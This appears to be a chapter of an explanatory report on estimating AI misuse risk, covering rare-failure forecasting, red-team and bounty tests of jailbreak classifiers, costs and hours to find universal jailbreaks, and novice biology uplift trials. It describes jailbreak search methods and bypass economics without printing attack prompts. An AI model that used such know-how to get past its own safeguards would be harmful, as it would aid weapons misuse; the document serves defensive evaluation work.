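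Critics may find the worst-case priors artificial, since the worst prior in this example puts all its weight on just two values of p, which no real engineer would believe. An assessor who knows more can specify more of the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that as the assessor does this, the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer.

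The approach can also handle some of the problems described above. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends it to tests that may be correlated. Other studies apply it to a system that moves to a new setting or replaces an older one, provided there is evidence that failure is no more likely than before. A company that retrains its assistant every day could use this kind of argument.

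Attackers who learn are harder to account for, because they give us reason to expect the assistant to fail more often in use than in testing. The company must also base its 90 percent on something other than the red team's results, or it counts the same evidence twice.

### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three treats every refusal alike, but some refusals are closer calls than others. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, use these differences to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. Their method has five steps:

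1. Collect a sample of requests from the same source as those the model will receive in use.
2. Measure each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which makes it easier to extrapolate from small probabilities to larger ones.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
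5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the points fall roughly on a line.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 requests, the tenth most effective works one time in a million (10⁻⁶) and the most effective works one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Moving from the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. The line implies that each further tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks it by another third, to about −2.7 and then −1.8. The most effective of 100,000 requests should therefore work about 1.7 percent of the time. Anyone who found that request would need about 60 tries on average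 to get a harmful answer, even though the company may never have seen one in testing.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast how effective the most effective request among 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers and judging them. They compared their forecasts with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

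| Forecast of the most effective request | Ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72 percent cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average to bring the overall average up to 1.7. Many of those misses may be harmless, since the average error in the probability itself was below two percentage points. But a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

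The forecasts usually erred on the side of caution, but about a third were too low, so a developer who wanted a conservative estimate would have to add a margin. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most effective request would elicit that information more than half the time.

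All these results assume that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues state these assumptions and acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their requests to the model. Their method can predict what happens when many more requests come from the same distribution, but not what happens when somebody invents a kind of request outside it. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular assistant may receive billions of requests a day.

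### Estimates of rare behaviour in 2026

More recent work has made small probabilities easier to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models (models that anyone can download). They recorded each model's most likely answer, then sampled 10,000 answers to every request.

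| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These models are far weaker than the ones that worry safety teams, and the results don't apply to an assistant with classifiers and account bans. The results do show that one refusal doesn't prove a model will always refuse.

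Because collecting 10,000 answers to every request is impractical, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They create a deliberately unsafe version of the model, collect answers from it, and weight each one by how much less likely the real model is to give it. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 harmless answers from the real model would have shown only that the probability of a harmful one is below 0.6 percent.

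This method improves on that of Jones and colleagues, which mostly relied on the probability of one specific answer, because it covers any answer that the judging program counts as harmful. But it works only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the real model, and it needs access to the model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial systems. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others. Angell and colleagues too use extreme value theory to predict the risk from requests they haven't tested.

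In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. They generate prompts from random numbers, score the severity of each answer, keep the prompts with the worst answers, and generate variations on them. They then repeat the process with a higher severity threshold. If they keep the worst tenth in each round, they can reach behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000 after five rounds, without having to measure anything rarer than one in ten in any round. They report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

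So far they have tried this only on answers that run on too long or repeat themselves. They tested ten open-weight models, plus GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong answers. The probabilities varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they warn against reading them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Better sampling doesn't solve the problem that attackers choose their own requests. The probability of a harmful answer depends on the distribution of requests, and the developer doesn't know which distribution attackers will produce. Automated searches for jailbreaks are closer to what attackers do, but Eshra and colleagues observe that a search finds where a model fails without measuring how often. Jones and colleagues add that searches can find failures too rare to matter and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. For misuse, how hard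 a failure is to find may matter more than how common it is, since a person who finds one can use it again. That is a reason to measure how many hours evasion takes, as the uplift model does, rather than count successes per million requests.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a perfect calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability of a catastrophe X, given an argument A, as

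P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed)

Suppose a safety case puts the risk at one in a million. There is a 1 percent chance that the case contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in a thousand. The total is

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 11 in a million

Ten of those eleven come from the possibility of a flaw. If more careful testing cut the original estimate to one in ten million, the total would still be about ten in a million.

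A 1 percent chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a 1999 analysis which concluded that a particle collider in New York had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing matter that could destroy the Earth. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the reported risk.

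The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to observe a world in which the Earth had not survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower than the original, so the flaw was harmless, but the people who approved the collider had no way of knowing that.

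Ord and colleagues sort flaws in arguments into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a model error when they left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The uplift model could go wrong in all three ways. Its basic idea, that safeguards matter only because they slow attackers down, might be mistaken, and so might its assumptions about how attackers behave. The example safety case also contains calculation errors. At least one copy has a wrong symbol, and the simulation counts some progress twice.

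If an argument puts a risk at one in a million, extra uncertainty tends to raise the estimate, because nearly any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that uncertainty could just as easily lower the risk, which they agree is true in general. Correcting for this uncertainty hardly matters when the original estimate is large.

In the worked example of the uplift model, the added risk was 13 deaths a year with safeguards and 163 without. If a flaw in the argument would mean that the safeguards do nothing, a 1 percent chance of a flaw raises the estimate only to 14.5. But a flaw might also mean that the experts missed a route to catastrophe. If the added risk in that case were 10,000 expected deaths a year, the same 1 percent would raise the estimate to 113. The size of the correction depends on how large the risk would be if the argument fails, which is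 the quantity people know least about.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so this reasoning would rule out everything. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments fail, and that a small remaining doubt can be acceptable when the stakes aren't too high. They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. In their main example, their correction raises a report's estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who thinks the paper's whole approach has a 90 percent chance of being mistaken should still estimate about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

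Ord and colleagues argue that conservative estimates aren't enough for rare harms, and that an estimate has to hold up despite possible errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Even if a developer chooses the most pessimistic value for every input, the equation that combines them may be wrong.

### How doubts add up

A safety case has many claims, and doubt about each one reduces confidence in the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues found that 95 percent confidence in a seven-part fragment requires about 99.3 percent confidence in every part. Two calculations lead to this figure. Multiplying seven equal confidences gives p⁷ = 0.95, so p is 99.27 percent. If the doubts are added instead, they can total at most 5 percent, which leaves 0.71 percent for each part and requires 99.29 percent confidence in it.

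The fragment concerns a promise to take a model offline within seven days if a new type of attack appears. To keep that promise, monitoring has to detect the attack within a day, staff have to revise the safety case within five days, and the company has to switch the model off within one more day. The seven parts are the evidence for each of these three claims, the reasoning that connects each claim to its evidence, and the reasoning that the three claims together are enough. Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative confidences of 60, 90 and 80 percent to the evidence and allowed for some doubt about the reasoning. They got an overall confidence of 20 percent when they multiplied the confidences, and zero when they added up the doubts.

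They list independence among the assumptions of both calculations, but subtracting the total doubt from 100 percent gives a valid lower limit whether or not the claims are independent. If the same problem would undermine all seven parts at once, 95 percent confidence in each would be enough for 95 percent overall. Each part therefore needs between 95 and 99.3 percent confidence, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Barrett and colleagues point out that in their fragment the same budget and staff may serve all three tasks, so some overlap is likely.

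These calculations also penalise thoroughness, because someone who breaks a vague claim into ten precise ones and admits a little doubt about each ends up with a lower confidence figure than someone who leaves the claim vague. Assessors can adjust the result by hand to allow for this, but Barrett and colleagues note that such adjustments are subjective and make safety cases harder to compare.

A developer can also be more confident in a claim supported by several separate arguments. Two independent arguments, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, have only a 1 percent chance of both failing. Ord and colleagues admire a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider that combines arguments this way. Its first argument is that any black holes would evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, known physics suggests that they couldn't shed their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already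 have produced similar black holes harmlessly. If that second argument also fails, the survival of dense stars shows that any such black holes would consume the Earth too slowly to matter.

Truly independent arguments are hard to find. Engineers once hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. Littlewood and Strigini report that this helped much less than independence would imply, because the teams made similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. A company could have the same problem if it supports its release decision with a capability argument and a safeguard argument that both rely on the same experts' picture of who the attackers are. If that shared picture accounts for half of each argument's 10 percent doubt, combining the two can't raise confidence above 95 percent.

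## Red-team tests of safeguards and the difference between testers and attackers

Tests of safeguards rely more on experiment than any other part of the argument, but they also depend on assumptions about who the attackers are. A red-team test measures how hard an assistant was to break for particular people using particular methods over a few weeks. The company needs to know how hard it will be to break for someone who wants to cause a disaster and may be able to copy a method that someone else worked out.

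### From test results to a curve

Researchers report the difficulty of getting past safeguards in hours, dollars or attempts per success. The input to the uplift model is in hours, and dollars and attempts are hard to convert into hours. In one recent campaign, described below, red-teamers sent about 198,000 requests and had one serious success. Sending that many would take a person more than five years at 100 requests a day, but a program could do it in a day or two if the company didn't ban the accounts it was using first.

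Every test also needs a rule for what counts as a successful attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an early Anthropic study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark each answer against a list of topics that a helpful answer would cover. They also told it to check whether the answer used key terms in the right context and offered concrete steps. A stricter rule for counting an attack as successful would have made the same safeguards look stronger.

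Each success adds a point to the evasion-cost curve. The curve's shape matters as much as the total. Suppose two testers each get eight answers in 32 hours. The first needs a new trick for every question and gets an answer every four hours. The second gets nothing for 30 hours, then finds a universal jailbreak and gets all eight answers in the last two. In the earlier example, a month of work on an attack involved 90 requests. If each tester continued with the same method, the first would need 360 hours in total to get 90 answers and the second about 52. Most of the large studies therefore look for universal jailbreaks.

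### Anthropic's bounty programmes

Sharma and colleagues protected a model with two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. The system refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by 23 percent. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their own version of that design and three newer ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). They offered outsiders up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. They classed an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions as a "high-risk vulnerability".

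| Design | Requests from red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million requests | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

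The final version has the lowest rate, but the evidence that it is better than the previous design is weak. If it had the previous design's rate, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 requests about 48 percent of the time. If it had the rate of the first design in the table, they would do so about 12 percent of the time. These calculations assume that requests are independent and that the earlier rates are exact, and both assumptions make the evidence for the final version look stronger than it is.

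Anthropic also changed the rules during testing. For the last two designs, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with marking guides, as practice. It raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and cut the reward for narrower attacks. Some of the fall in the rate may therefore reflect a change in what participants looked for.

A footnote in the paper qualifies the zero in the third row. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using substantial effort and automated tools. Testers in the programme had found none in more than half a million requests.

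Cunningham and colleagues estimated from system logs that red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final version. The person who found its one high-risk vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it. Estimates of the time needed to evade the safeguards therefore depend heavily on the attacker. Dividing the total hours by the one success gives 1,736 hours, which might be a reasonable estimate for an attacker of average ability working alone. An attacker as good as the successful red-teamer would need 30 hours, and anyone who received the method from that person would need only the time it takes to use it.

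### Hours of expert time

In-house specialists at the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. Finding them is taking longer, at least for some kinds of request. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes a 40-fold difference in the time its experts needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, gave the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

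A developer can't apply such a figure from one domain to another. Davies contrasted 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer also can't assume that safeguards will improve as models become more capable. In Davies's data, general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, and he credits the progress in safeguards to engineering effort.

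The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the increase in the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, from minutes to hours, as "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That is fair as a description of experts' time, but the effect on risk could be far smaller. A universal jailbreak only has to be found once, and taking 7 hours instead of 10 minutes to find it would hardly matter to someone who plans to spend six months on an attack.

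In the uplift model, a safeguard that takes an expert 7 hours to jailbreak reduces risk noticeably only if novices are much slower. A novice who took 50 times as long would need 350 hours, or about two months of full-time work, and many people would give up. None of these studies measured the ratio of novice to expert time. A developer making conservative assumptions would set it to one, and the 40-fold improvement would then barely lower the estimated risk.

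### A price in dollars

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same 1,500 attacks on four commercial models in the summer of 2026 for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks by combining known components at random, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber harms.

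Timm and colleagues tested in stages to save money. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, and tried it on 24 more only if it worked on at least half of those. They then tried the attacks that passed the second round on the full set of 72. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for a given model and domain if it worked on at least 75 percent of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
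|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude the value of anyone's time. They also depend on the method of calculation. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, FAR.AI's launch page, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, apparently the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who screens candidate jailbreaks cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success. An attacker who runs the full test on every candidate would pay $954. Varying the assumptions changed the prices but not which models were cheapest to break.

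For the two models that withstood the attacks, "more than $14,200" is a lower bound on the average cost of drawing random attacks from the same pool until one succeeds. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000. Timm and colleagues convert that limit into the lower bound on cost. The real cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, or the pool might contain no universal jailbreak.

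The bound applies to an average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If the true average were exactly $14,200 and every candidate had the same chance of succeeding, about one attacker in ten would succeed before spending $1,500. The bound is the same $14,200 for every model and domain where the search found nothing, so it mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched and can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

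It is also less than the maximum of $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice to spend. A developer would need a clean run about twice as long to show that a novice couldn't afford this search.

A different search might cost less. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's responses to decide what to try next. They consider these attacks more expensive but potentially more effective against strong safeguards. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says in the podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* on The Cognitive Revolution that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute had already announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

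The search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, even Grok 4.5, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the automated graders missed many successes. When people checked a sample of answers, they found that the graders had missed 20 of 60 real successes in biology. If the graders missed a third of successes on every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent and fail the 75 percent test. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because ten expert-guided attacks did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect the comparison between models, which seems right for the other domains, where the differences are huge.

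### How attackers differ from testers

Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" when conditions in use differ from those in the test. For safeguards, the shift has several sources, which don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

Differences in **skill** usually make the estimate too pessimistic, because red-teamers know more about jailbreaking than most attackers. In FAR.AI's tests, the experienced red-teamer's attacks were about 12 times as likely to work as random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, some novices in the example safety case may be as good at getting past safeguards as the people the company hires. For example, a professional programmer who jailbreaks chatbots as a hobby but knows no biology counts as a novice.

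The effect of **motive** is less clear. Testers have nothing to fear from the police, so they may try things that a real attacker would consider too risky. But a bounty hunter stops when the money no longer justifies the effort, while an attacker with a grievance may keep going. One full $35,000 prize spread over the 1,736 hours of Anthropic's last campaign would come to about $20 an hour, which is poor pay for a security specialist.

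**Patience** matters for similar reasons. The expert times above are all under a day, while an attacker may keep trying for years. Clymer and colleagues want some red-teamers to spend months searching.

**Legal limits** bind only the testers, who can't, for example, use a stolen identity to get a new account.

Attackers can also switch to another model, which a test of one model doesn't account for. A person whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5. The weaker competitor's availability lowers the calculated added risk for the company with strong safeguards without making the public safer, because the baseline includes what people could do with other companies' assistants.

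The assistant also changes after release, and retraining is only one of the risks. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can work as jailbreaks even when the classifiers are sound, so testing the classifiers in isolation could miss them.

Finally, the test requests may not match what attackers ask for. Clymer and colleagues want the requests to cover each stage of an attack in realistic proportions and to be kept hidden from the people who build the safeguards. But giving a red team a realistic list of questions about building a weapon is itself dangerous. A developer may substitute safer questions, but it then has to show that it did not train the assistant to refuse these more thoroughly than the real ones.

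FAR.AI used 360 requests that language models had written or selected. Outside experts reviewed half of them and partly disagreed about how workable and harmful the chemistry and explosives requests were. The 75 percent rule also matches real attackers poorly, because an attack that reliably works on half the requests doesn't count as universal but may still supply everything a particular attacker lacks.

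A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one attack and 32 percent under another. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, which weakens the argument that jailbroken answers are too unreliable to be dangerous.

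### The average tester and the best attack

The two remaining differences are how many people try to get past the safeguards and how they share what they find. UK AISI expects more people to try once an assistant is in use. Together, these differences undermine one premise of the example safety case.

The developer argues that the hours measured in the test are a conservative estimate of what novices would need, because red-teamers are on average more competent than novices and are well resourced and motivated. This is reasonable if every attacker has to find their own way past the safeguards. But if novices can copy the best method anyone has found, the average tester's time is the wrong measure. The developer then needs to know how soon the first outsider will succeed and how easily others can use the result.

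Suppose each of 20 red-teamers would need 200 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and each of 10,000 hobbyists who try after release would need 1,000 hours. If everyone works independently and has a constant chance of success per hour, a group's expected wait for its first success is the individual average divided by the number of people in the group. That wait is 10 hours for the red team and 6 minutes for the hobbyists, even though each hobbyist takes five times as long on average.

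Real crowds are less efficient, because people try the same few ideas and most would never succeed. But even if only one hobbyist in 100 had any chance, those 100 people would still match the red team's 10 hours. A company would need strong evidence about the crowd before it could assume that 20 professionals will stay ahead of it.

Most of the hobbyists mean no harm, but Clymer and colleagues recognise that people who aren't attackers may find and share jailbreaks, and that novices could then cause much more damage. They define a universal jailbreak as one that a program can apply or that is trivial for a person to apply, so copying it takes no skill. Their testing after release and their simulated collapse address this problem, so their argument doesn't rely only on the premise about average competence. But once people can share jailbreaks, that premise can't establish that the measured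 hours are conservative.

According to FAR.AI's launch page, some of the successful jailbreaks used components from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. However, Timm and colleagues adapted what they found, because they expected companies to have patched the exact wording of widely shared prompts. The underlying ideas kept working in new forms, so a novice may need to rework a famous prompt to succeed. A developer could measure how easily novices copy jailbreaks by giving published ones to people with no experience and timing them. That time would be a better input to the uplift model than the time an expert takes to invent a new jailbreak.

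### Rules for the red team

Clymer and colleagues propose a set of rules to make the test at least as hard on the safeguards as real attackers would be.

The company hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk. It drops those who do much worse than the others. Participants in the public bounty programme earn money only when they succeed. Red-teamers shouldn't hold equity in the company, because a successful attack could delay a release that would make them richer.

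These rules deal well with boredom and conflicts of interest. They do less to keep the team varied, which Clymer and colleagues also want. A contractor with a poor score may be pursuing an unusual idea that hasn't worked yet, and dropping that person makes the team more uniform. Rewards also affect what testers look for. When Anthropic moved money towards universal jailbreaks, testers had less reason to report narrow ones, which matter most for harms that need only a few answers.

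Other rules give red-teamers the same access as novices or better. They may word requests however they like and take them in any order. They get any information about the safeguards that the public will have. They also see a score after each submission and can try again five minutes later. A real novice often cannot tell that an answer is wrong and might lose weeks by acting on it. A more cautious version of the test shows red-teamers the correct answers in advance, so they can spot and fix the model's mistakes.

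These conditions give the red team an advantage over a novice attacker. But the most capable outside attackers may have more computing power or better automated tools than the red team.

The company also keeps the red team's attacks out of its training data, except for what goes in through ordinary patching. Otherwise the assistant might learn to stop only these testers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly compared classifiers using only attacks from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. If the red team finds a serious hole before release, the company will want to fix it, and afterwards the same testers' results are a poor guide to how the assistant would do against other attackers. The company therefore needs new testers for each round, but the supply of experts is limited.

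Bounties and black-market purchases come closer to showing what the best outside attacker can do. A bounty that stays open after release can reach the same people who might otherwise post a jailbreak online, but it works only if they choose to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

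The company in the example safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls below what a novice might pay. The market price directly estimates the cost of the best attack on sale, whoever found it. But a seller can sell the same jailbreak again, and people who share one in a private group may never put it up for sale. If the company finds nothing for sale, it has the same kind of evidence as FAR.AI had for Fable 5, a lower bound that covers only the places it searched.

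That leaves continuous testing and fast patching, which are meant to limit how long a shared jailbreak stays useful. Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to test patching when jailbreaks are rare. The company makes several variations of a known jailbreak, gives each to a different red-teamer, and sees how far they get before the patch stops them. This would show whether the patch blocks the method behind the jailbreak or only its wording.

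Once the company relies on patching, it can no longer estimate the risk from the red team's hours alone. It also has to know how often a working universal jailbreak reaches people who would misuse it, and how long each one lasts. If four a year became public and each worked for ten days, the safeguards could be bypassed for 40 days, or 11 percent of the year, whether the red team had needed 7 hours or 700. A test before release can't measure the frequency or the duration, so the company has to get both from its record of deployed systems.

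## Trials of how much AI helps untrained people

The uplift model requires curves for a novice's chance of success without an assistant (p_none) and with an unsafeguarded one (p_pre). Red teams cannot supply these curves. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts to estimate them, but a randomised trial can measure something close to them. Researchers recruit untrained people, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, and count the successes in each group. Random assignment should make the groups about equally talented and diligent, so if their success rates differ by more than chance would explain, the AI is the likely cause.

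It would be unethical to ask volunteers to build a weapon, so researchers give them harmless tasks that need similar skills. A developer can then take the ratio of the success rates with and without AI and apply it to an estimate of how often real attempts succeed.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers used harmless materials and told participants what to achieve but not how.

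One group of 76 people could search the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. Because the classifiers were off, the trial is evidence about p_pre, and a developer still needs red-team results to estimate the effect of safeguards.

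Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of three core tasks as the main outcome.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with AI as well | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
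| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The last row represents five people without AI and four with it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but every interval includes 1, so chance could explain any one of the differences. The evidence is strongest for growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with AI succeeded at this task, compared with 63 percent of those without. That difference is statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for making several comparisons.

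### How much the trial rules out

Hong and colleagues expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, far more than actually did. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. They calculate that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

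They combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. The model estimates that people with AI succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as people without it, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the last row of the table by coincidence.) They did this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it less reliable than a planned one, though other versions of the model gave similar combined estimates.

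In the worked example of the uplift model, 13 people a year die without the assistant. If deaths rise and fall in proportion to success, the trial implies the following for an assistant with no safeguards:

| Effect of AI on success | Expected deaths per year | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (lower limit) | 10 | −3 |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 18 | 5 |
| 2.62 (upper limit) | 34 | 21 |

The same trial's results are consistent with AI lowering the risk by about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times the original level. With a threshold T of 20 deaths a year, the company could release the assistant without safeguards if it relied on the central estimate, but not if it relied on the upper limit. AI could actually lower the success rate if it gives novices bad advice they can't recognise, but a cautious developer would count the estimated fall in risk as zero.

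Although this interval is wide, it still excludes many possible effect sizes. In the original example, which used invented figures, the unsafeguarded assistant raised deaths from 13 to 176, a factor of more than 13. Anyone who proposed that factor for mid-2025 models would have to explain why real attackers gain so much more from AI than these volunteers did.

The ratio of 1.42 applies to a single task, and multiplying it across the steps of an attack can overstate the effect of AI. For the three core tasks together, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the single-task ratio would give 2.9, and cubing its upper limit would give 18. One reason for the difference is that the same people tended to succeed at all three tasks. If the tasks had been independent, only one or two people in each group would have finished the sequence.

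Risk may not rise in proportion to success either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with a fivefold uplift. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak only about doubled.

### Why written tasks give larger effects

Trials of planning and other written work have found more uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift in tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The paper adds that earlier uplift studies were very small, some with 8 to 10 participants.

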